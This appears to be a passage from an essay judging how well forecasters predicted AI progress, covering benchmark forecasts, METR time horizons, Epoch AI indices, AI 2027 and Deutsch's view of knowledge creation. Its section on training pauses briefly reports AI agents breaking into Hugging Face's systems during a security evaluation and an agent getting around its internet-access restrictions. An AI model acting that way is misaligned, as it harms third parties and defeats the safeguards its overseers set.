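Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results. Forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022, and it scored 50.3 percent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, and the result was 68 percent. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasts were better on the other two benchmarks. Progress in recognising actions in videos was somewhat faster than expected, and progress in classifying deliberately altered images was somewhat slower, but the forecasters had given both results some probability.

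The forecasters had some excuses. The 50.3 percent result came out on the day the forecasts were due, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40 percent chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90 percent range, but he was fairly sure he would have missed on MATH anyway. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on width. The group gave only about a 25 percent chance that anyone would beat the June 2022 score by 2026.

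Few systems had been tested on MATH, and all had scored close to zero, so the forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that they could have looked at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. Collecting such cases would have given them a base rate for very large jumps.

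Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score of 69.6 percent in June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution.

He had also listed improvements that he thought could raise scores on MATH. He expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He forgot that later models would also train on more data. He thinks that about 8 of the 18 percentage points gained may have come from a training step that researchers had added only to make the model lay out its solutions line by line. So his forecast of the score was good even though he was partly wrong about the methods. Two forecasts are very little evidence, but they illustrate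 how someone can predict a rate of progress without knowing what the discoveries behind it will be.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which also produced the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, had 169 participants. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the AI results that occurred.

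| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about one chance in 32,000 of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500. But they were not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. The table therefore shows something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. A single event with a probability of 10 or 20 percent is not very remarkable, so the experts' forecasts look reasonably good.

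The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology, so a general habit of expecting too little progress cannot explain their errors about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

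The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extrapolation. This is useful evidence for trend extrapolation, though the institute notes that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which such rules predict easily. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to participants' beliefs about the risk of extinction, so the results don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

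### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Later forecasts of benchmark scores were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how well 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted the year's progress. They made their forecasts at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; the human baseline is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
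| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

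The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were too close to the results to be easily explained by guessing. They slightly overstate the forecasters' skill, though, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent around the time of the survey, and many participants probably knew that the year would start with a jump. Medians also don't show whether forecasters were well calibrated. The group predicted the effects of AI less accurately than its test scores, partly because it had less data on the effects to extrapolate. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later.

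The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun regularly surveying a panel of experts. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

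The difference between 14 and 33 percent is only about three problems, because the set had just 15. GPT-5.2 solved five, and 14 percent would have been about two. A reader pointed out that the four previous leaders had each solved one problem and had together solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the models' combined total. The problems also change over time, and models may score lower on later sets. However, the official result cannot fall below 33 percent, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low by at least 19 percentage points.

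In spring 2026, when the time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest horizon would be by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

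Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, so the median expert was in effect extending METR's old trend. A doubling time of four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

### Extending METR's trend by one year

Which part of a trend a forecaster extends can matter a great deal even over a single year. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the 50 percent time horizon had been doubling every 207 days. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. The trend therefore predicted

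60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 190 minutes.

METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly four times as much.

The 95 percent interval for this measurement is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 5.3 hours (318 minutes) is well above the forecast. The trend would have reached that lower end only if it had started from a horizon of 100 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 60. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. If the 12-hour estimate still needed the full 20 percent reduction, it would fall to 9.6 hours, three times the forecast.

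The size of the speed-up is harder to establish. With a start at 60 minutes, any doubling time from about 57 to 144 days is consistent with the interval. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warns that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its abilities end. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the organisation had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

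The size of the error also depends on whether each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it does not. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour, so a model that improves slightly can quickly progress from the shorter tasks to the longer ones. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Some of the fast growth before 2025 may therefore reflect the choice of scale, but the increase from one hour to twelve falls within the steady range, so Fithian's result does not explain it.

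A forecaster in early 2025 had a reason to expect faster growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) notes that METR's original report had said progress might have sped up. A forecaster who assumed a four-month doubling time would have predicted about seven hours, which is inside the interval. But that meant trusting a short recent stretch of data over six years of history, and it was hard to know at the time whether that was wise.

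In January 2026 an employee of METR faced the same choice and chose a forecast in between. Extending the longer trend gave somewhat under 20 hours for the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR had measured Opus 4.6, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed more than 100 hours. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, already above the 20th percentile of her January forecast, and said that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its existing tasks.

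METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November report, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A forecast range is of little use if no one can measure whether the outcome fell inside it.

A related forecast failed even faster. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict the length of task that models could do without writing out intermediate reasoning. Their median prediction was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives OpenAI's September 2026 model a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, and no lower than 8. The model came close to the limit of this test too, but even the lowest estimate exceeds the forecast for 2028.

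Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it offers a check that does not depend on a few very long tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. The analysis used data up to December 2025, so later models can test it. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives 166 for September 2026 at the new rate and 159 at the old one. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month.

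The index did have a trend break, and extrapolation worked well again once forecasters had noticed it. A forecaster who missed the break would have been about seven points too low after a year, or six months of progress at the new pace. That fits Ho and colleagues' finding that an extrapolation from September 2024 would have underestimated the following year only slightly. Such small errors are tolerable over a year or two, but they accumulate in longer forecasts.

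### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project graded the predictions that its scenario *AI 2027* had made for 2025 and estimated that actual progress was about 65 to 75 percent of the predicted pace. If that continued, an event that the scenario placed two years after its publication in April 2025 would happen after 32 to 37 months, between December 2027 and May 2028. The scenario was clearly too fast, but after a year at this pace its dates would be off by only three or four months, a much less serious error than if progress had been a tenth as fast as predicted.

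One of its worst predictions concerned uplift, or how much AI speeds up the developers' own research. This surprised one reader of the grading, who had expected uplift to rise with the time horizon. The group's members also made individual forecasts for 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of them did worst on RE-Bench because they predicted faster progress than occurred. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* moved the group's expected dates slightly earlier again.

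In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that even accurate forecasts of time horizons mislead people about real work. Using data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI, he finds that the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. He had no comparably detailed data from Anthropic. A heavily redacted METR study from November, mentioned in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Both findings may be right, since AI that still fails at long assignments can help developers a lot.

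In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin offers an explanation for the gap. He points out that a computer had to be able to score every task in METR's original set, that no task involved working with other agents, and that few penalized mistakes. Real work often has none of these advantages. His conclusion that people can learn almost nothing from the chart is too strong, because models that could not do even these tidy tasks would certainly fail at messier ones. But a forecast of the time horizon can be right while a forecast of practical effects based on it is badly wrong.

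Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a fixed set of tests, has moved later. As of July 2026, it was August 2028.

A forecast date can move later even if the earlier forecast was reasonable. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20 percent chance of happening each year, which puts her median about three years away. If three years pass without the event and she learns nothing else, her median will again be about three years away, because she still believes the yearly chance is 20 percent. There was about a 50 percent chance of this outcome from the start. It would count against her only if it happened on many questions or kept happening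 on this one. A survey median that moves by 13 years in one year is harder to defend, because one year's evidence should not normally change a well-considered view of the next quarter-century that much.

### Pauses in training

In 2026 some developers paused parts of their training, which compute forecasts had not allowed for. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that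 OpenAI would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

Epoch AI listed credible reasons why its trends might not hold, but did not include developers stopping because of what their own systems had done. People had campaigned for a pause since 2023, so the possibility was already known. Compute forecasters had left it out or thought it too unlikely to mention.

The effect on compute was probably small at first. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a pause halts that growth for two weeks, compute ends up about 6 percent lower than it would have been. A six-month halt would lower it by more than half. The loss would be smaller if companies kept buying chips and used them for something else. A pause only makes smaller training runs more likely, so it cannot cause a run to exceed an upper bound such as Epoch AI's estimate of the largest feasible training run in 2030.

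Kay and King could still use the episode to support their view. Companies may plan chips and power years ahead, but people also decide whether to use them. An error range based on past compute growth would have drawn on no examples of a leading developer choosing to stop. A catch-all entry would have covered the pauses without indicating when they would come or how long they would last.

### What current methods were not supposed to do

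Deutsch and his followers hold that AGI needs a discovery that more computing power cannot replace. If they are right, systems built with current methods should do badly at any task that requires an idea nobody has written down.

The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. This is strong evidence that language models can reason through very difficult problems. But the people who set the problems already knew the answers, so solving them adds nothing to human knowledge.

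New theorems are a better test, but much of the evidence is still unchecked. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. When a proof passes the computer check, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that nobody had already proved it.

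A month earlier OpenAI had claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Forecasters had expected a solution to any of these problems to take years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) covers only solutions by an AI system working on its own. Its median forecast, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035, with about a 26 percent chance before 2030. Metaculus also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so a company's announcement does not settle the question.

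If even a few dozen of the new theorems turn out to be correct and original, it will be hard to argue that current methods only repeat what people have written. A Popperian could reply that the model merely recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians often do that too, and the claim can't be refuted if "recombination" covers everything a machine proves.

The results in research are more favourable to Deutsch. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had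 helped discover a new enzyme system, but a Copenhagen group told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

METR also tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, with up to $10,000 for each attempt, sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup, so they would have achieved about 4 percent with $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the models' ideas were usable and praised one as clever, but found many not very original. Neither of the two best models was the latest by autumn, so newer ones might do better.

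These tests come closer than FrontierMath to measuring what Deutsch means by creating knowledge, because the models had to decide what was worth trying. But they do not measure whether a model can produce the hard-to-vary explanations he has in mind. A proof can establish a theorem without explaining much about why it is true, and a faster training run may come from a change nobody understands. A benchmark also supplies the problem, whereas Deutsch's universal explainers choose their own. A model could therefore score 100 percent on every existing benchmark without refuting him. The poor results on METR's open-ended tasks do not confirm his theory either, since a later version of the same methods may do better.
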